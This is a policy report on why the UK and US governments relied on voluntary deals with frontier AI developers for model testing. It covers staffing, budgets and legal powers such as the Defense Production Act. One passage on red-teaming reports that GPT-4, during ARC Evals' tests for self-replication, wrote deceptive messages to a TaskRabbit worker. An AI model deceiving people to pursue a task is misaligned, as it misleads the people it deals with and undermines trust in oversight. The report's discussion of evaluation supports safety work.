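# Government dependence on AI companies' expertise and model access as a reason for voluntary deals

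## What deals did governments strike, and what did they need from the companies?

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the British and American governments struck voluntary deals with the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies promised, in varying terms, to let outsiders test their models and to share information about dangers. No statute required them to make these promises or keep them. Officials wanted to know whether a model could, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They had few people who could find out, and the models that mattered most were unreleased and on the companies' own computers.

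### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) defined it as a model that can handle a wide variety of tasks and at least matches the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined it as a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Officials can apply the UK definition by comparing test scores, but the second definition is harder to apply because nobody has established whether a new model has dangerous abilities when it comes out. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wrote "could" and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough marker.

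Very few companies built such models in 2023. The British paper named OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google's DeepMind and Anthropic (maker of Claude). It put the cost of developing a leading model at tens of millions of pounds and predicted that this would soon rise to hundreds of millions. The cost has since reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A government could in principle have built its own model, but it would have needed specialised staff as well as the money. The £100 million that Britain set aside for its AI taskforce in 2023 would have paid for a few models at that year's prices and perhaps none at today's.

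### Why someone has to test them

A frontier model gains its abilities through training rather than having them programmed in. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve these predictions. In a second stage, developers train the model further on smaller, curated datasets to steer its behaviour. During this process it becomes able to write working code or answer questions about chemistry, although the first stage only trains it to predict the next word.

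Developers who know how much computing power and data will go into a model can estimate quite well how accurately it will predict text, but they cannot say which particular abilities will come with that accuracy. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) treats this combination as the central policy problem of the technology. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of abilities that had appeared rather suddenly as models grew, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps, but the case for testing holds either way, because nobody could say beforehand which abilities a new model would have.

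Even with access to a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Bengio and colleagues still counted this among the basic obstacles in 2026.

So someone has to run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm from tests of whether it is inclined to. In red-teaming, one kind of evaluation, testers attack the model to find failures. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, ARC Evals tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. During the tests, the team had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

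Such tests are better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when told to reason step by step. The companies didn't fully know what their models could do either. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. But a developer's staff know how they built the model and can examine it more closely than an outsider who only sends it questions. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for internal testing. The size of an outside tester's disadvantage depends on skill, time and the depth of access the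 company allows.

### People, models and a legal right

A government that wants its own answer needs staff who can design and run these tests, access to the model early enough for the answer to matter, and the legal power to require that access if the company refuses. In 2023 both governments were short of all three. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its model-testing body, acknowledged that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies and that governments could not verify the results.

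These shortages have different remedies, so they are better treated separately than grouped as "dependence". A government with money and patience can hire testers without any company's consent, though it may well be hiring them from the companies. Hiring does not give it access to an unreleased model. Only the developer can provide that, so the government has to negotiate for it unless the law compels the developer. To gain a legal power, a government must find one in existing statutes or get the legislature to pass a new one, and the companies have no formal say in that beyond the right to lobby.

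Fixing one shortage also doesn't fix the others. If a government has skilled testers but no early access, they can study a model only after its public release. Officials who have access but no skilled testers must rely on the company's own account of its product. The result is much the same if they have a right to inspect but no inspectors.

Officials seem to have recognized at least part of this at the time. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) reported that the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, planned to press Congress for "capacity," "experts," and "regulatory authority". The list did not include early access to the models, the one item that companies could grant without Congress.

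Companies also needed governments to some extent. The British founding paper argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model would be useful to someone making a weapon may therefore want help from government experts.

Company staff also helped tell governments what to ask for, which shows that the expertise was in the companies. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind and had co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Shevlane and colleagues wanted policymakers to make external audits compulsory, while Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation unlikely to suffice and discussed licensing. These positions do not fit very well with the view that industry was writing its own rules.

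### The deals in order

- 24 May 2023: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary measures, and the executives agreed to work closely with the new Foundation Model Taskforce. The statement contains no promise of access to models.
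- 12 June 2023: Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the same three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* pointed out that this did not necessarily mean complete access to the models or the underlying code.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies followed in September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
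- 2 November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies backed joint work on testing new models before and after release, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) as its own contribution.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the federal standards body NIST, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted.

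The promises became more specific over these fifteen months. They did not become any more enforceable.

### What the White House text promised

Two of the eight commitments of July 2023 bear directly on what governments could learn, and both are weaker than their headings.

The first is a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming". The companies agreed to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal harms such as bias. Each company would design its own testing programme for every major new model release in scope, making some use of "independent domain experts". It would presumably choose the experts too, since nobody else is given that job. No agency is named as a tester, and NIST is mentioned only once, as the source of a risk-management framework that companies might adopt.

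The numbered commitment on testing also sets no deadline for completing the tests, and the companies did not promise to withhold a model that performs badly. The document's introduction does mention a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) describes the companies as "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", and KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that the signatories had for the first time all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

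The second commitment is headed "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments", including information about dangerous capabilities. The companies agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. The companies also promised to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". If a company had joined an industry forum but told the government nothing about its next model, it would have been hard to show that it had breached the commitment.

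Elsewhere in the document, the companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. These reports gave officials only the information available to any other reader. The companies could also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, but it covers the findings a security official would most want to see.

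The deal covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so it excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The document's only provision on access to model weights was a promise to restrict it to people whose jobs required it. This was a precaution against theft and would not have stopped a company from giving a government tester access.

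The commitments gave no agency a right to test a model. Fortune (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, and WilmerHale found no common set of tests and no enforcement mechanism. EPIC, a privacy group, called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

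The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and KTVZ quoted the White House official Bruce Reed as saying that external red-teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a collection of comments from the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre welcomed the step on the condition that it led to binding regulation. US AISI did not announce agreed access to the models themselves until thirteen months later.

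### Two questions

Governments may have negotiated because they depended on the companies, but the sequence of events also fits other explanations. A government that badly wanted AI investment might have preferred voluntary deals even if it had a full staff of testers and statutory powers. Sunak announced the access pledge in a speech that promoted Britain as the best place in the world for technology businesses.

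Reed expected governments to emerge from this dependence stronger, because the testing would build up their capacity and prepare the ground for regulation. A week after Sunak's speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that without a legal framework the companies could influence how Britain approached the safety of their own products. Which view was closer to the truth depends largely on what each government would have been left with if a company had refused.

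## How much expertise in frontier AI did governments have?

In June 2023, the British department responsible for AI had one frontier AI researcher of its own to turn to if the companies refused to cooperate. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that month to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In his first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. The one researcher among them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Rajkumar advised the secretary of state on policy, so it seems nobody in the department was testing models.

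That count covers only one department. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the defence laboratories may well have employed people with relevant skills, and GCHQ's director joined the taskforce's advisory board. But the companies had promised early access to their models through the taskforce, so it needed its own testers.

### A total of years

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. The total passed 50 years after eleven weeks, thanks to recruits who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations. At the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of 150 years.

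Counting years of frontier AI experience is sensible for a team that starts with one person, because only people who have worked on the technology add to the total. A department can't raise it by giving generalists new job titles. But "150 years" could mean fifteen people with ten years each or fifty with three, and we can't tell from it how many of them work for the government full time. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. Hogarth's reports also don't define a year of frontier experience. Someone who has trained large models at a company knows things about them that a university theorist doesn't, and both may lack the biology to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work.

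In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers and a combined 168 years of experience. If the two figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each, so the team was experienced but small. Total experience had tripled in the seven weeks before the end of October, but then rose by only 12 percent by January. David Krueger, an early recruit, returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, agreed to a looser arrangement.

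Hogarth had called the total years of experience among the AI Safety Institute's researchers its "core KPI", or main performance indicator. Three months later, the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave only the number of technical researchers, which was more than 30. The goal was to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year.

### NIST's money, buildings and deadlines

For the United States, the evidence from 2023 and 2024 is more about money and buildings than people. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on testing AI models, and NIST announced US AISI within days of the order. In February 2024, six members of the House were still asking their colleagues for an additional $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

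Congress then cut NIST's overall budget for the 2024 fiscal year. The agency's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs, and scaled back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised the AI work but worried that it would draw attention away from NIST's core programmes. A coalition letter from the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) put the cut at more than 10 percent. The coalition wanted Congress to give NIST another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, since existing law let the agency spend at most $10 million a year on US AISI.

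NIST's laboratories were in poor condition too. More than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others told the Washington Post in March 2024 about black mould, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and unreliable internet connections, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Leaks matter less for testing a chatbot than for calibrating instruments, but unreliable internet is a more serious problem for testers who reach the model online, and decaying buildings can't have helped recruitment.

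WIRED reported a worry in Washington that NIST, which had new duties and few experts, would have to rely on the companies' expertise. The House Science Committee was concerned about outside research groups. In a letter of 14 December 2023, quoted at length in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), the committee's leaders from both parties told NIST to award its research money openly and on scientific merit. They said that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had received too little expert criticism. They also warned against haste, since building good sets of tests could take years.

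POLITICO's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* covers a planned partnership between NIST and RAND, a research organisation with ties to the AI industry. NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they meant to give research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition, according to a committee spokesperson. The agency didn't mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. A footnote in the committee's letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

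Three of the letter's signatories (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte) also signed the request for $10 million two months later. They wanted the institute to exist and be funded, but objected to NIST getting its expertise from a small group of outsiders without a competition.

### Why the experts worked elsewhere

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has contrasted the technology with earlier ones that the Pentagon funded. When a defence department pays for a technology, its officials write the contracts, see the test results and get to know the people who built it. Private investors paid for frontier AI, so most of that knowledge built up inside the companies. Hogarth praised the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, for "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, but Ilott's team was not building the technology itself and had to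 ask three companies for access to their models.

Governments struggled to close the gap because AI companies paid more. The taskforce's second report called persuading leading researchers to join the government its "hardest challenge". "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote, adding that prestige and the chance to learn also drew researchers to the companies. Government pay was still comparatively low in May 2026, when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that UK AISI staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Many of them had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

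American officials face almost the same pay ceiling. The ordinary federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, though NIST can use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more. Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer, had already warned that much higher wages were luring experts to private labs, according to a 2025 Lawfare article on the government's loss of AI staff.

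Governments were also short of computing power. Hogarth wrote of a "compute divide" between industry and public-sector researchers, and the taskforce supported Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Researchers need a great deal of computing power to retrain a model or study its inner workings, but much less to send questions to a model on the company's machines. The Institute for Progress estimated that computing for a well-equipped American testing centre would cost just 8 percent as much as staff and overheads, so people are the main expense in ordinary testing.

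Governments also hire slowly. Hogarth's taskforce was an exception in its first eleven weeks, but it had unusual backing. Sunak released Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, to direct it. Even so, the team had to get past "difficulties and bureaucracy" that Hogarth later left readers to speculate on. In the United States, the agency that was supposed to be recruiting was under a hiring freeze.

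Private funding and high salaries explain why the experts were in the companies in 2023, but choices by Congress and successive administrations did a good deal to cause the shortage in Washington three years later. The American testing centre's budget stayed small, at $10 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. The Institute for Progress reckons that NIST's leaders could redirect much of that account if they chose. It estimates that a fully equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, which it notes is about the price of one F-35 fighter.

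### Secondees, advisers and contractors

Hogarth's first report justified the taskforce by the need for "a neutral third party", so that companies would not be assessing their own work. To build one quickly, the taskforce drew on people and organisations that already knew the companies well.

Some joined the institute as employees. Jade Leung, later its chief technology officer, had led work on AI governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind, where he had run a safety team, to become a research director. Others kept their outside jobs. Gal divided his time between the institute and Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of models' effects on society.

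Outside organisations supplied much of the remaining expertise. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, agreed to help assess risks before the Bletchley summit. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the overlap between AI and cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led a safety evaluation of the code-writing model Codex while at OpenAI, led the firm's work. RAND was also among the first partners, a few months before its planned work for NIST drew criticism in Congress. The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024.

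These arrangements gave Britain skills within weeks that would have taken years to develop through training. They also created several kinds of conflict of interest, the most obvious of which was financial. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his team would test, and he sold his stake after taking the job. The sale removed the conflict at considerable cost to him, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion.

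Conflicts of interest that arise from people's careers are harder to manage than those that arise from shareholdings. A tester who came from OpenAI may want to go back, or may have friends there. The taskforce applied the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard civil service rules on jobs taken after leaving, but Whitehall had not designed these for a body that recruits so heavily from the few firms it examines. ARC Evals, a partner organisation, had a similar problem because it needed developers' consent to test their unreleased models. Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had co-founded ARC, the organisation that ran ARC Evals, and had previously run a team at OpenAI.

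The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude, so staff who came from AI companies should not be assumed to have gone easy on their old employers. People who have built these systems probably know better than anyone where to look for faults. The bigger worry is that outsiders may never hear about some faults, because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

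American officials have come to favour short stints in government. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported. Six months earlier, when lawmakers questioned him about the loss of government scientists, the discussion was about recruits from companies who could return to their private-sector jobs afterwards, according to Government Executive (2026). Being able to return makes government work more attractive to people who would otherwise give up a large salary for good. But it also means that an official might test a product while its maker holds a job open for them, which is a more direct conflict of interest than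 having once worked there.

### Cuts, budgets and departures since 2025

In February 2025 the new Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Fortune (2025) warned that this could end US AISI, because most of its employees were still in their first year or so, which made them easier to dismiss. A week later Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that technical staff might be spared, including everyone at the institute, which was still examining frontier models for national security risks. The institute survived and became CAISI in June 2025, when the Commerce Department gave it a new mandate centred on national security and foreign competition.

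According to Lawfare's article, a bipartisan group of senators had suggested bringing AI experts into government through the US Digital Service, a unit of technologists, but the Trump administration later turned that unit into DOGE, its cost-cutting service.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director as well as staff. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

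The published budget figures cover different periods, and some of them are only proposals:

| Amount | What it is | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| £360 million | Government backing for UK AISI | Several years | The New York Times |
| $10 million | Money Congress gave the US centre | Each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| $15 million | The US centre's working budget, including part of a federal loan | Fiscal year 2026 | Institute for Progress |
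| $27 million | The president's request for the US centre | Fiscal year 2027 | Institute for Progress |
| $20 million | Funding in a bill before the House | Each year | FedScoop |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's view of what the US centre needs | Each year | FedScoop |

The ABC News article puts the American allocation of $10 million for a single year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI, close to what the Institute for Progress thinks an American equivalent would need. Comparing the £360 million with one year's $10 million would make the difference look far larger than it is. The United States has a much larger government and is home to most of the leading developers.

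Members of both parties say they want to spend more. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill in the table in June 2026. Obernolte, its sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". In October, Britain announced another £120 million for its institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

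### What Britain could and could not hire

Britain has closed much of the gap in skilled staff between government and AI companies. UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They can design their own tests and attack a model's safeguards without a company's guidance. The institute also built Inspect, software for running evaluations, and has made it available for free since 2024. It will have to keep recruiting, because staff on temporary stints eventually leave and the pay gap with companies has not narrowed. The United States also has a working centre, but with an eighth of the UK institute's funding and no settled leadership, it remains much closer to where it was in 2024.

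Both governments still depend on the companies for the models themselves, and in one respect Britain's dependence is growing. The package the Treasury announced in October, which ministers presented as a way to rely less on foreign technology, included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will be separate from UK AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, so at the companies' prices their contribution could be worth twice the government's.

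Governments also still lack information. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. The Institute for Progress describes an information asymmetry between American AI companies and policymakers. It says companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and policymakers get infrequent briefings that tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Hiring from the companies helps only for a while, because former employees know how their company built its models only up to the day they left, and the methods change quickly.

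## Did governments have a legal power to inspect frontier models?

In 2023, neither the British nor the American government had a clear legal right to test a frontier model before its developer released it. Commentators often explain that year's voluntary deals by saying that no law let officials inspect such models, which is nearly right for Britain but less accurate for the United States. American presidents had been able to demand information from companies since 1950, and Joe Biden used that power on AI developers in October 2023.

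The word "inspect" can refer to four different powers:

- receiving a company's own reports, for instance on tests it has run
- demanding particular documents, including ones the company would rather keep to itself
- running government tests on the model
- delaying or blocking the model's release

Officials learn from a report what the company looked for and chose to write down. Internal documents may also reveal results the company left out. Officials have to test the model themselves to find a danger the company never looked for. If they find one and have no power to block the release, they can only ask the company to wait.

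### The Defense Production Act as a survey tool

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War to let the president direct industry towards military needs. It is best known for Title I, which lets the government make a company put a defence order ahead of its other work. Section 705, in Title VII, allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can demand information from "any person" and has discretion over what is needed.

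In practice, section 705 mostly supports industry surveys. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the surveys. BIS chooses an industry that matters to defence and sends its companies a mandatory questionnaire. A company that refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the statute also allows up to a year in prison. Officials must keep most of the answers confidential. BIS then writes an assessment of the industry, as it did for information and communications technology in February 2022. In November 2026 it was about to survey some 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, a project that Newsroom America lists under the DPA.

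BIS had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI. The Act defines national defence broadly, including homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. So the White House could probably have sent the leading developers a compulsory questionnaire in the summer of 2023 instead of negotiating with them.

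### What Biden's order made companies report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

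Companies had to report on their training, including planned runs, and on how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

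These requirements filled two gaps in the July commitments, which did not clearly require companies to give the government the dangerous findings they kept out of their public reports, or to tell officials about a model before training it.

Commerce was to define which models and computing clusters the reporting rules covered. In the meantime, the order set three thresholds:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations)
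- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster of linked machines in one data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second

A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at 40 percent it would take about a month. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. That threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because models trained on biological sequences are much smaller and their dangers more specific.

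The order's general threshold was high for 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. So the order, like the July commitments, was aimed at the next generation of models.

### Results without a right to test

Section 4.2 gave the government the power to receive companies' test results. It did not let officials query an unreleased model, choose which tests a company ran or repeat a test to check its result. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. The guidance might have pressured companies to test in a particular way, but their own staff or contractors would still have done the testing. The section also did not let the government delay a release, even if the results were alarming.

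The order came just over three months after the July deal, so the White House had obtained voluntary commitments before it used its power to compel. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024. Seven months later, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to their models. The American government was therefore still negotiating for access when companies already had to send it their test results. This is good evidence that compulsory reports were no substitute for access to the models.

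The Commerce Department released few details of how the early reporting worked. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, had acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send them questions on the subjects the order covered. BIS never finalized the rule. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

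The revocation did not change section 705 itself, so Trump or a later president could order the same reports again without asking Congress, as long as the DPA was in force.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether Biden could use the DPA in this way. Their objections included that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI called these arguments "legally dubious", and they seem weak against section 705, which mentions neither production targets nor emergencies. A duty to report also restricts a company much less than a ban would.

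LawAI was more worried that Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis", with no end date, whereas BIS surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment. Even the ordinary surveys had been criticized. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that unease about the power long predates the argument over AI. Nobody had sued over the reporting duty when LawAI wrote its memorandum, and the order's revocation left courts with no reason to rule on it.

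### Four expiry dates in fifteen months

Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The latest long renewal ended on 30 September 2025, and these provisions lapsed until November, when Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December Congress extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the report's updated edition (2026).

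Congress renewed the Act before that date, but only for ten weeks. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

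The DPA's power to compel information lapses unless Congress renews it, but a few of the Act's provisions never expire. One is section 708, which lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that AI companies could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities or even to agree on a pause in training.

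### Other American laws

LawAI also looked for other existing laws that might help the government track or license AI development. It ranked them by how relevant and realistic they were, starting with the DPA. The table keeps this order and leaves out the most remote candidates, such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law.

| Authority | Possible use on frontier models | LawAI's view of its prospects | Main obstacle |
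|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and tests | Reasonably likely to be used again | Unusual in peacetime as a continuing duty |
| Export controls | Licences for sending model weights abroad or publishing them | New uses likely | Free-speech law; an exemption for published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Safety evaluations before a company sells access abroad | Already invoked for checks on foreign cloud customers | Needs a foreign threat; exempts "informational materials" |
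| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing data centres in a war or emergency | Unlikely | No president has ever used it |
| Conditions on federal funding | Audits by government experts before release | Reasonably likely | Companies can turn down the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Industry studies; cases against deceptive companies | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing | Designed for harm to consumers |
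| Review of foreign investment | Conditions on investments in AI companies | Unlikely to be used directly | Needs a foreign investor |

Only two of these would give officials a plausible way to have models tested by someone other than the developer, and both are indirect. Under the emergency powers act, the president might forbid American companies to sell subscriptions overseas until their models had passed an evaluation. The government might also refuse federal contracts to any company that released a large model without an expert audit. LawAI thought courts would probably uphold safety conditions in contracts for AI, but a company with enough private customers could avoid them by giving up its government business.

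Export controls come closest to a power to block a model's release. BIS can write to a company and impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It did this to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, when it restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. LawAI considered whether BIS could send a similar letter to a developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. In the 1990s, American courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. Model weights may be easier to control because people can't read them as they read source code. But export controls would not give officials a right to examine the model first, and they would do little about a model that only Americans could use.

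LawAI's short answer to whether existing laws could support full oversight was "no". It had deliberately included long shots in its list, so the list's length is not a measure of the government's power. But the list does show that American officials had more than one way to demand documents. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, require confidential business information from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The agency used it in January 2024 to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors about their partnerships. The FTC can also demand records when it investigates a particular company. About a week before the White House announced its July 2023 deal, which included voluntary promises from OpenAI, the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for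 records on how it dealt with the risks of its models.

### When a company breaks a public promise

The FTC can also enforce some voluntary commitments after the fact, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test LawAI sets out, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or action that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning roughly that it could affect what they buy or use.

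A company might announce that outside experts test every major model before release, keep telling customers so, and then release a model that no outsider has tested. If customers relied on that representation when they chose the product, the FTC could argue that the company had misled them. The FTC would not need a statute on AI, and the company could not defend itself by saying that it had made the promise voluntarily.

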